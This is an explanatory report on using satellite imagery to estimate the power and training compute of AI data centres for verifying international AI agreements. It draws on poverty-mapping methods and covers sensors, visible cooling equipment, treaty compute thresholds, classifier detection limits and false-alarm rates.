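# Satellite Estimates of Economic Activity as a Model for Verifying AI Training Compute

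## Estimating a hidden quantity from images taken overhead

Satellite estimation means inferring a quantity on the ground from its visible effects in images taken from orbit. Economists use it where nobody collects reliable figures. Even if a government has not surveyed incomes in a village for ten years, daytime images show the village's roofs and roads, and night images show whether it has electric light. Richer villages tend to differ from poorer ones in these respects, so a researcher with income figures for some villages can use images to estimate incomes in the rest. Poverty maps of whole countries are now made with this method.

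The same reasoning applies to AI data centres, which house the chips used to train and run AI models. Companies seldom publish how many chips a site holds, and a government with a secret programme would not disclose the number at all. The chips need electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which the site must remove. Much of the equipment that supplies the electricity and removes the heat stands outdoors. An analyst can try to use that equipment to estimate a site's power, then its number of chips, and finally its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), while computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

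### Proxy, ground truth and error

A proxy is something observable that is used to estimate a quantity that usually can't be observed directly. Ground truth is a direct measurement of that quantity, such as a household survey or a power meter reading. Calibration means fitting the relation between the proxy and the quantity on cases where both are known.

Take an invented case. A researcher wants to estimate daily consumption per person from the share of roofs that are metal, since families often replace thatch once they can afford to. Surveyors have visited four villages, where 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of roofs are metal, and found consumption of $1.50, $1.90, $2.70 and $2.90. The straight line that best fits those points is:

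consumption = $1.00 + $0.025 × (percentage of metal roofs)

A held-out test applies this line to places that played no part in fitting it. Suppose surveyors then visit four more villages:

| Metal roofs | Estimate from the line | Survey result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.75 | $1.60 | +$0.15 |
| 50% | $2.25 | $2.60 | −$0.35 |
| 70% | $2.75 | $2.40 | +$0.35 |
| 90% | $3.25 | $3.40 | −$0.15 |

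The usual score for such a test is R-squared, which is one minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared differences between each survey result and the survey average. Perfect estimates score 1, estimating the average for every village scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Here the squared errors sum to 0.29 and the squared differences from the average of $2.50 sum to 1.64, so R-squared is 1 − 0.29/1.64, or 0.82. On the four villages used to fit the line, it is 0.95. Some drop from that score is normal because the line was fitted to those four.

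R-squared also depends on how much the places differ from one another. If the test had included only the two middle villages, whose true values are $2.60 and $2.40, the same errors would have given a score of about −11, because those values barely differ. A high score across a varied set of places can therefore hide a poor estimate of any one of them. Economists can often accept this because errors at individual places can cancel in an average. In the example, the four errors cancel, and the estimate of average consumption across the villages is exactly right. But the estimates for the two middle villages are off by about 14 per cent, and someone checking a single data centre has no other sites to average out an error like that.

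For data centres, ground truth comes from sites whose capacity or power draw is known from a source independent of the images, such as a utility's records. Few AI sites have been confirmed this way, whereas household surveys cover thousands of villages.

### The sensors

Satellite sensors differ in what they record and in their resolution, which is how much ground each pixel covers. Revisit time is how long it takes before a satellite, or a group of them, can photograph the same place again.

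| Sensor | Resolution | Revisit time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night lights (VIIRS, on US weather satellites) | about 750 m | nightly | free |
| Optical, public (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | about 5 days | free |
| Optical, commercial | about 30 cm, finer for a few products | daily or better, to order | about $15 to several hundred dollars per km² |
| Thermal infrared, public (Landsat 8 and 9) | 100 m | 8 days | free |
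| Thermal infrared, commercial (HotSat-2) | 3.5 m | to order | by purchase |
| Radar, public (Sentinel-1) | about 5 m by 20 m | 6 to 12 days | free |
| Radar, commercial | 25 cm to 1 m | daily or better, to order | by purchase, per scene |

The prices for commercial optical images come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst. A single recent, sharp image costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, so watching a known site is affordable but searching a country is very expensive. One complete pass over China would cost more than $140 million at the list price of $15 per square kilometre. Older images are cheaper and easier to get, and many are free on Google Earth.

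An image's resolution limits what an analyst can count. A data hall 200 metres long and 100 metres wide fills 200 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, enough to show that someone has put up a large building and roughly when. A cooling fan 3 metres across is smaller than one pixel and can't be made out, but in a 30-centimetre image it is ten pixels wide. In a night-light image the entire campus may occupy only one or two pixels, and the light from its outdoor lamps has little to do with how hard the chips inside are working, so night lights are much less useful for estimating compute than they are to economists.

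The remaining two types, thermal infrared and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), do not record reflected sunlight. Thermal infrared sensors measure the heat that surfaces radiate. They can help distinguish a site's power draw, what it is using at a given moment, from its power capacity, the most it can use, because an idle site and a busy one can look identical in daylight. Until recently, public thermal images were too coarse to separate one building from its neighbours. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has pixels small enough that the Federation of American Scientists expects useful signatures from individual buildings. SAR sends out radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes. Unlike ordinary optical satellites, it works at night and through cloud, so it can fill gaps over rainy regions. The study lists both types as subjects for further research on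 data centres.

### What an AI data centre looks like from above

The largest building on the site is normally the data hall, which holds the racks of chips. It has a flat or gently sloping roof, often white or pale to reflect heat. The building alone is easy to mistake for a warehouse, so the Federation of American Scientists advises looking at what is around its edges. A big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, while a data hall has power and cooling equipment close by. Most of that equipment is visible in images at 50-centimetre resolution or better.

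Cooling units are the most informative part, because their number and size limit how much heat the site can shed. Cooling towers stand in rectangular clusters with large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes in neat rows, each with a grid of small fans that can be told apart only in the sharpest commercial images. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so overhead images don't show them. Backup generators, often diesel, are long thin boxes lined up along the hall and, unlike chillers, have no fans. Some sites also have gas turbines as a main power source, recognisable by their round exhaust stacks.

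A substation lowers the voltage of power arriving from the grid. In the United States, it appears from above as an open grey lot with steel frames and box-like transformers. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, it may be inside a building. Local differences like this make it risky to apply rules learned from American sites to sites elsewhere.

At Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for a new substation on the northwest side. Images from October 2025 show another substation of about the same size to the southeast. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it too could supply about 150 MW, which matches the further 150 MW the utility had announced. But the estimate was calibrated on a single case, and the match is weaker evidence than a held-out test would give,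 because the utility made its announcement in May, months before the images were taken. The northwest substation was also supplying only 142 MW, with another 8 MW coming from an older one nearby, so the study concludes that exact figures may be out of reach.

Overhead images do not show the chips inside a data center. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing, argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that indoor hardware is hard to assess this way, but defends the narrower use of images to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

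An analyst needs two more quantities to relate what is visible outside the building to the chips inside. IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment uses, without cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is total facility power divided by IT power. A site that draws 100 MW at a PUE of 1.25 has 80 MW left for computing. Most large modern sites have a PUE between 1.1 and 1.4, so a wrong guess would put the estimate of IT power off by perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

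Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip from 2022) that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, take 10 MW as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. This is about right for a site full of H100s but too low for a site with newer chips, which do more work per watt.

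### What verification would have to establish

Verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement follow its rules, became a practical concern for AI in 2026. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", in a letter quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed global coordination as the third step of a plan to slow AI development, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Later that month, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but the announcement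 does not limit computing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Overhead images can help with part of each task. They can help show whether a declared site, one that its owner has reported to the verifying party, is as described. They can also help show that no large undeclared site exists.

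These two tasks call for quite different evidence. With a declared site, the analyst knows where to look and has a reported figure to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works this way with nuclear facilities, using satellite images to evaluate what states report and to plan inspections (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

To rule out an undeclared site, a verifier must search everywhere and draw a conclusion from finding nothing. The strength of that conclusion depends on the detection rate, the share of such sites that the search would find. Suppose the verifier initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has one hidden site. If the search would find such a site nine times in ten, an empty result lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If it would find the site only half the time, the chance falls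 to 11 per cent. The detection rate must itself be estimated, which requires ground truth about sites that have been successfully hidden.

No published scheme relies on images alone. Baker and colleagues base theirs on six other layers, including security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and protection for whistleblowers, and count satellite images as a less robust supplement. Wasil and colleagues give remote sensing more prominence, as one of the "national technical means" that a state can use without the other side's consent. These positions are compatible, because chip-level methods could reveal far more about what a data centre is doing but require access and equipment that does not yet exist at scale, while satellites are already in orbit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a University of Oxford research group, estimates that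 states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, for example by installing purpose-built verification hardware.

### The limits in current treaty proposals

How much images can contribute also depends on what a treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements or verification schemes and found that four set numerical limits. The strictest of the four is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. The others are a 2025 proposal for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

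| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 1.5 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | 15 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 4 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 4 years |

The last column assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed. Ten thousand H100s correspond to a site of about 10 MW, and satellite detection becomes unreliable below roughly that size. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, a site that small would need years to exceed the limit, so a verifier could concentrate on much larger ones. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, even a 1 MW site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore do not depend on spotting buildings. Their draft prohibits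 holding more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities, and would also locate chips through supply-chain records, intelligence work and inspections. Their ban would also cover training at the scale of existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Two of the proposals also cap computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 5,000 H100s, counting 8-bit operations), and Aguirre would prohibit those above 10^20 (about 50,000). Overhead images are better suited to checking these caps than to checking limits on training runs, because speed is a property of the installed equipment. A training run's total compute also depends on how long the chips ran and what they were doing, and a building's exterior gives little indication of either.

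Koopmanschap and Barten expect a treaty's limits to fall over time, wherever they start. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a limit meant to hold AI below that level has to come down, and verifiers must be able to find smaller sites.

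## How satellite images came to stand in for income surveys

Economists began estimating wealth from satellite images because household surveys are expensive and, in many poor countries, rare. *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016) reports that 14 African countries ran no survey between 2000 and 2010 that could yield a national poverty rate. Even where surveys exist, they reach few people. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020) calculates that an African household would take part in a survey less than once every 1,000 years, while satellites get a clear view of its village at least once a week on average.

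### Why night lights fail among the poor

Economists first used nighttime images. Night lights track the output of whole countries well enough to serve as a check on official GDP figures, but they don't reliably show differences between poor villages. Jean and colleagues compared brightness with household spending in four African countries and found that places near or below the international poverty line, then $1.90 per person per day, are nearly all dark, so two villages can look the same even if people in one spend twice as much as people in the other.

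Brightness also depends on things other than wealth. A crowded poor district can give off as much light as a rich, sparsely populated one. In southern Nigeria, some very bright pixels come from oil companies burning off gas, and the areas around the flares are not especially rich.

Daytime images show features that vary even among the poor. In the surveys that Jean and colleagues used, roofing material and distance to the nearest urban area both change fairly steadily with spending. But it is difficult to turn a photograph into numbers that a regression can use.

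### How a poverty map is made

Most poverty maps of Africa start with the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the United States has funded. A typical survey covers several hundred clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, with about 25 households in each. Interviewers ask whether the household owns things such as a phone, a television or a car, and about its floor, toilet and water supply, but they do not record what people spend.

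Statisticians combine the answers into one wealth score, usually with principal component analysis, which weights the items so that scores vary as much as possible between households. Items that tend to occur together, such as televisions and good floors, get large weights. The average score in a cluster serves as its ground truth, but an imperfect one, because possessions are a proxy for living standards. In three countries where Yeh and colleagues had data on both assets and spending, asset scores explained only about half the variation in spending between villages.

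Next, the researcher cuts out a square image, or tile, around each cluster. Yeh and colleagues used tiles of 224 by 224 pixels from Landsat, a series of public US satellites. At 30 metres per pixel, a tile is 6.72 km across, far wider than most villages. Tiles need to be this wide because the DHS protects privacy by shifting the published coordinates at random: up to 2 km in towns, up to 5 km for most rural clusters and up to 10 km for one rural cluster in a hundred. Yeh and colleagues estimated that this shifting alone reduces the variation their model explains by about 7 percentage points. To remove clouds, they took the median of each pixel's clear views over three years.

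Such a tile, with seven bands of light, contains about 350,000 numbers, far too many for a regression on a few thousand villages, so the researcher compresses it into a shorter list of numbers called features. One feature might be high where there are straight roads, another where there are ploughed fields. Researchers usually compute the features with a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image, records where each one matches, and applies further filters to the results. The early filters respond to edges and corners, and the later ones to larger patterns such as a street grid.

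A regression then relates the features to the wealth scores. If x₁ to x_K are a tile's features, the estimate is:

wealth = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K

With thousands of features and only hundreds of villages, ordinary regression could match every surveyed village perfectly and still be useless elsewhere. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise:

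(sum of squared errors) + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²)

The second term penalises large weights, so a feature gets a large weight only if it improves the fit across many villages. Researchers choose λ, the strength of the penalty, by trying several values on villages left out of the fit. To make the map, they compute the same features for every tile in the country and apply the weights. Yeh and colleagues produced a map of Nigeria in under 30 hours, including the time to train the network. A national survey takes months or years and costs $1 million to $2 million.

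The last step is the held-out test, which is easy to get wrong. Two villages 3 km apart have tiles that largely overlap, so a researcher who fits the model on one and tests it on the other is partly testing what the model has memorized. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, avoided this by grouping all places closer together than 9.5 km, the diagonal of a tile, and never splitting a group between fitting and testing. This rule joined so many Egyptian neighbourhoods along the Nile into one chain that they had to cut it up and discard the places near the cuts. They divided the remaining 67,829 neighbourhoods, in 38 countries, into five parts and used each in turn as the test set. A harder test leaves out whole countries to show how well the method works where nobody has run a survey.

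### Borrowing labels from night lights

Neural networks normally learn from very large sets of labelled images, but a survey of a few hundred villages provides relatively few labels. In *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping*, Xie, Jean and colleagues (2015) proposed using night lights as a substitute label, because they are available for the entire land surface of the Earth. Jean and colleagues tested this approach more fully a year later.

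The researchers began with an existing network trained to sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "hamster" and "weasel", which had given it filters for edges and corners. They trained it further to predict how bright a place is at night from a daytime image of that place. They then dropped the brightness predictions and fitted a ridge regression from the network's features to the survey results.

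Night lights can help even with villages where they fail as a direct measure. Among better-off places, brightness varies together with roofs, roads and distance to town, so a network trained to predict brightness learns features that capture them. Those features still vary among villages that are all dark at night. The final regression is also fitted to survey figures, so it does not necessarily carry over the confusion between crowded places and rich ones.

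The models explained 37 to 55 per cent of the variation in household spending between clusters in Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda and Malawi. For asset wealth, with Rwanda added, the range was 55 to 75 per cent. To check that this wasn't luck, Jean and colleagues randomly assigned images to the wrong villages and retrained the model, 1,000 times in each country. None of the retrained models did as well as the original.

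The model's improvement over night lights was smallest among the poorest clusters. Below the poverty line, it beat night lights in 81 per cent of trials, but the share of variation it explained was only 4 percentage points higher on average. Below twice the poverty line, the gain was 10 points, from roughly 12 to 22 per cent. The model still left most differences among poor villages unexplained, and the high overall scores came largely from telling richer places from poorer ones.

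Models were less accurate outside the country they were trained on, though often only slightly. Jean and colleagues could not test whether their method detects change over time because they lacked a good series of high-resolution daytime images.

### Larger samples and simpler features

Yeh and colleagues assembled a much larger sample, of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, surveyed between 2009 and 2016. Using free images, they trained one network on daytime tiles and another on night-time tiles. Both were trained directly on the wealth scores, without first being trained to predict night lights. In countries left out of training, the combined model explained 70 per cent of the variation between villages on average, and never less than 50 per cent. When the results were averaged over districts, the figure rose to 83 per cent, because errors in individual villages partly cancelled out.

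Training directly on wealth worked better than the transfer method of Jean and colleagues, even with fewer than 1,000 villages. More surprisingly, a network trained only on night lights did almost as well as one trained only on daytime images, probably because Yeh and colleagues gave it the whole pattern of light across a tile and allowed for a curved relation with wealth. A straight-line model based on average brightness did far worse. They too found that their model was better at separating rich villages from poor ones than at separating the poor from the nearly poor.

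Night lights explained less than 1 per cent of the change in village wealth between two surveys, while models using daytime images explained 15 to 17 per cent. When the researchers instead built an index from the changes in what each household owned, daytime images explained about 35 per cent of the variation in that index at village level and up to 50 per cent at district level.

All of this still required a specialist to train a network. Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2021), in *A generalizable and accessible approach to machine learning with global satellite imagery*, showed that random features can do nearly as well. Their system, MOSAIKS, takes thousands of 3-by-3-pixel patches from randomly chosen spots in the images. It slides each patch over a tile, measures how closely the two match at every position, sets weak matches to zero and averages the results to get one feature per patch.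 A patch from a city, for example, gives a rough measure of how urban a tile is. The features don't depend on what is being predicted, so a central server can compute them once, and researchers can then use them in ridge regressions to predict whatever they have measured on the ground.

Rolf and colleagues tested MOSAIKS on 100,000 tiles across the United States, each about 1 km wide, with 8,192 features per tile. The same features gave very different accuracy depending on the quantity:

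| Quantity | R-squared on held-out tiles |
|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.91 |
| Night lights | 0.85 |
| Population density | 0.72 |
| Elevation | 0.68 |
| Road length | 0.53 |
| House price | 0.52 |
| Income | 0.45 |

A neural network trained separately for each quantity scored only 0.04 higher on average, and combining the two methods helped little. This suggests that accuracy is limited mostly by the images. Tree cover is visible from above, but house prices and incomes also depend on things like school districts and tax policies, which satellites can't photograph. Other researchers have since used MOSAIKS for larger maps. *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources* (Marty and Duhaut, 2024) included its features in wealth estimates, and *Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index using satellite imagery* (Sherman, Proctor and colleagues,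 2026) used them to map an index that combines several measures of development.

*Microestimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) has the widest coverage of wealth itself. It maps the populated parts of 135 countries in squares of 2.4 km, combining satellite images with data from mobile phone networks, topographic maps and Facebook. Pettersson and colleagues list the model's published R-squared as 0.56. According to *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data*, a study of Indonesia, the index is only relative, so it can show which of two areas in the same country is richer but can't be used to compare areas in different countries.

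### Satellite embeddings and the latest accuracy figures

Since 2025, researchers have been able to download much richer ready-made features called embeddings, which are short lists of numbers that a large neural network produces to summarise a place. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google model of the same name that condenses a year of observations from several sensors into 64 bytes for each 10-metre square of land. Google released yearly sets of these embeddings for 2017 to 2024. In 15 tests on subjects such as land cover, crops, tree types and evaporation, but not income or wealth, the model's errors were about 24 per cent smaller on average than those of the next-best method.

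Pettersson and Daoud (2025), in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, used 37 surveys covering about 16,600 clusters in 25 African countries to train and test models that estimate poverty from satellite embeddings. A small network using only the embeddings reached an R-squared of 0.55 on surveys left out of training. Adding information about nearby settlements raised it to 0.57. These scores are lower than those of the best specialised models, but the method needs very little storage and computing time. The embeddings took up 45.6 megabytes, while the underlying images would have taken up 51.5 gigabytes, and each model trained in under 15 minutes.

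Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, give a reason to expect limits from fixed embeddings. They adapted their model, Tempov, and a rival, Prithvi-v2, to wealth data from Malawi in two ways. Retraining part of the network worked consistently better than fitting a linear regression to its fixed embeddings. With the linear regression, Tempov reached an R-squared of 0.39, while Prithvi-v2 stayed near or below zero. The researchers did not test AlphaEarth, whose embeddings may suit the task better.

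Tempov's main purpose is to measure change. Fields look quite different in the dry and wet seasons, and a model can mistake that for economic change. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues first trained Tempov on three million pairs of images showing the same place in different seasons, rewarding it for giving both images similar features. They then adapted it to wealth scores from two full censuses in each of two countries, about ten years apart:

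| R-squared on held-out areas | Malawi | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth in the earlier census | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Wealth in the later census | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Change over ten years | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Change, with only 5% of the earlier census data | 0.31 | 0.29 |

These results for change are much better than those Yeh and colleagues got in 2020, but part of the difference comes from the ground truth. A census covers every household in an area, while a survey covers a couple of dozen at most. When Tempov had little data from the earlier date, it too lost more than a third of its score in Mozambique and more than half in Malawi.

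Change is hard to measure because it is the difference between two estimates, each with its own error. If wealth differs between places with a standard deviation of 1 and the estimates have a typical error of 0.5, R-squared for a single year is 1 − 0.25/1, or 0.75. If the errors in two years are independent, the error in the estimated change has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. If true changes have a standard deviation of only 0.5, their variance is 0.25, and R-squared for change is 1 − 0.5/0.25, or −1. Maps that are accurate for each year can therefore give worse estimates of change than assuming the average change everywhere. Errors that stay the same from year to year do cancel, which helps when monitoring a single site over a long time.

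Across Africa as a whole (42,993 clusters in 34 countries), Tempov reached an R-squared of 0.63. When Zheng and colleagues left a country out of the training data entirely, Tempov still ranked that country's places well, but the overall level of its estimates was less reliable. To track this, they also reported the squared correlation, which ignores errors that affect all places equally. In the invented village example from the previous section, adding 50 cents to every estimate would leave the squared correlation at 0.82 but cut R-squared to 0.21. A verifier should care about R-squared, because it is possible to know which of two data centres is larger without knowing whether either exceeds a limit.

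Pettersson and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.75 for Africa, one of the highest recent scores; the eight earlier papers they list range from 0.56 to 0.76. Their model also gives each neighbourhood a range that should contain its true wealth score nine times in ten. The original ranges did so only 79.5 per cent of the time, so the researchers measured the misses on neighbourhoods they had set aside and widened every range by the amount needed. The corrected ranges had a median width of 28.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Around an average neighbourhood, a range that wide runs from households with basic floors and few possessions to households with televisions and refrigerators.

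That is too wide for many decisions about individual places. When Pettersson and colleagues used the single best estimate to decide which neighbourhoods fell below a poverty line of 20 points, they misclassified 20 per cent of those below it and 13 per cent of those above. To hold both error rates to 5 per cent, they had to leave 31 per cent of neighbourhoods undecided and in need of a survey. The correction also assumes that new places resemble the ones kept aside. This is a serious problem for data centres, because the confirmed sites may be quite unlike the one being checked.

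### Learned and physical proxies

Poverty maps rely on learned proxies, meaning that the link between what the image shows and the quantity of interest comes from data rather than a law of nature. For example, richer families often buy metal roofs, so a model fitted to surveys will associate metal roofs with wealth. If a government then hands out free roofing sheets, the roofs will improve while incomes stay the same, and the model will overestimate wealth until someone refits it to a new survey. The Nigerian gas flares are a real case of a proxy failing, since their bright light does not indicate wealth as bright light usually does.

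A physical proxy is a consequence that the quantity cannot avoid having. The heat from a data centre is a good example. Once a site is running steadily:

heat leaving the site ≈ power draw

If a site's cooling units can remove at most 120 MW of heat, its chips cannot run at 200 MW for more than a short time. This limit follows from conservation of energy, so it holds in any country, for any chip design, and for both secret and public sites.

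Proxies that rely on indirect correlations need much more ground truth than those that rely on a physical relation. Rolf and colleagues found that with 500 training tiles instead of 64,000, their model kept 87 per cent of its accuracy for forest cover but only 28 per cent for income. Weak, indirect correlations take a lot of data to learn, and nobody has confirmed anything like 500 AI data centres. Using a physical relation requires finding only a few constants, such as how much heat a cooling unit of a given size can remove, and manufacturers' specifications include some of these.

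Physics links a data centre's heat to its power use, but most of the other clues are proxies whose relationship to power has to be learned from observation. Floor area is a guide to a hall's power only because builders tend to pack equipment at similar densities, and newer halls can use far more power in the same space. The number of backup generators depends on how much of the site the owner wants to keep running in a blackout.

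Even an estimate from cooling equipment depends partly on patterns learned from other sites. Suppose an analyst counts 50 identical units, each able to remove 2 MW of heat, and concludes that the site can support 100 MW of computing. If ten of those units are spares, the true figure is 80 MW. The analyst can't calculate the number of spares from conservation of energy and has to infer it from other sites, whose owners may have installed a different share of spares.

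## Finding data centres and following their construction

An analyst has to find a data centre before counting its cooling units. If the owner has declared the site, or a newspaper has named the town, finding it may take only minutes. But a verifier looking for undeclared sites has to search whole regions. A large country has too many big buildings for people to inspect each one in high-resolution images, so a computer would have to screen them first.

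### How a classifier scans a region

The method is close to the one behind poverty maps, except that the model estimates a probability instead of a wealth score. The researcher again turns each tile into a list of features, either with a neural network or by downloading satellite embeddings. A much simpler model, called a classifier, then relates the features to the answer. With logistic regression, a common choice, the probability that a tile contains a data centre is:

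p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_K x_K))

The x's are the tile's features, and the weights are learned from tiles that people have labelled. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) applies this design to land cover and physical change. It also tests a random forest, which combines the predictions of 400 decision trees. It repeats each experiment with five random splits of the data because a model can score well by chance on a single split.

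To search a region, the verifier picks a cut-off, such as 0.9, and sends every tile that scores above it to an analyst. A lower cut-off catches more real sites but also flags more ordinary buildings.

In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) report the best public test of such models on data centres. They collected free radar and optical images of 18,756 pieces of infrastructure that volunteers had tagged on OpenStreetMap, a public map. Each image tile was 600 metres across, with 10-metre pixels. The models had to sort the tiles into types such as airports, solar farms, substations and data centres. The researchers assigned whole 200 km-wide blocks of land to either training or testing, so that neighbouring sites stayed together.

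They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of tiles labelled as data centres that really are) and recall (the share of real data centres that the model finds). The best model scored 77.6 per cent on data centres. A model that found 78 of 100 data centres, and was right about 78 of the 100 tiles it labelled as data centres, would score about the same. The best model had been trained on ordinary photographs from the web, and it beat models trained on satellite images. It did much worse on substations, scoring between 27.5 and 46.2 per cent, partly because different types look nearly identical at this resolution.

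A real search would be harder than the benchmark. Every tile had a piece of infrastructure at its centre, so a model could do well by telling data centres from airports and solar farms. Guthrie and colleagues did not test whether the models could tell a data centre from a warehouse.

In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier specifically for data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller sites (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). This result is the main evidence for the claim that satellite detection works down to about 10 MW.

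The evidence is thin. Four small sites are too few to show that small sites are always missed, because a classifier that finds half of them would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites Clymer's sample contained, and finding all of them means little without that number. A classifier that finds only three in four large sites would still find every site in a sample of ten about 6 per cent of the time. A researcher would need 59 finds without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the classifier finds at least 95 per cent of large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier wrongly flags, and they acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis.

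### Why small sites are hard to recognise

There is also a physical reason to expect detection to get worse with size. Koopmanschap and Barten trace how the cooling equipment changes as a site shrinks, using manufacturers' designs and a US government survey of commercial buildings:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Similar equipment on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
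| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², but 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so a cluster of towers beside one is suspicious. Towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site would usually have air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

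Even a large data centre may lack a clear signature. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public database of large AI data centres, notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside. Such a building can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, which would probably put it above 10 MW. A classifier that relied on outdoor cooling could therefore miss a site well above the supposed limit. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

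### Why rare sites produce so many false alarms

Even an accurate classifier gives mostly wrong answers when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, and 20 of them are undeclared AI data centres. The classifier flags 95 per cent of the real sites and 1 per cent of everything else:

real sites flagged = 0.95 × 20 = 19

other buildings flagged = 0.01 × 999,980 ≈ 10,000

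Only about one flag in 530 points to a real site. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 53,000 for half the flags to be right.

Analysts could check the flagged buildings in sharper images. Checking 10,000 buildings at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person. At $500 per image, this would cost $5 million, far less than the $140 million or more for a complete pass over China. If the analysts kept 95 per cent of the real sites and 1 per cent of the others, 18 real sites and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for an intelligence agency to investigate.

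This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, but some buildings would be misidentified by both. Other data centres look the most similar, since the same cooling and backup equipment can support servers that store photographs or run websites. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. A verifier could remove the known ones from the list, but would still need to find out what the rest contained.

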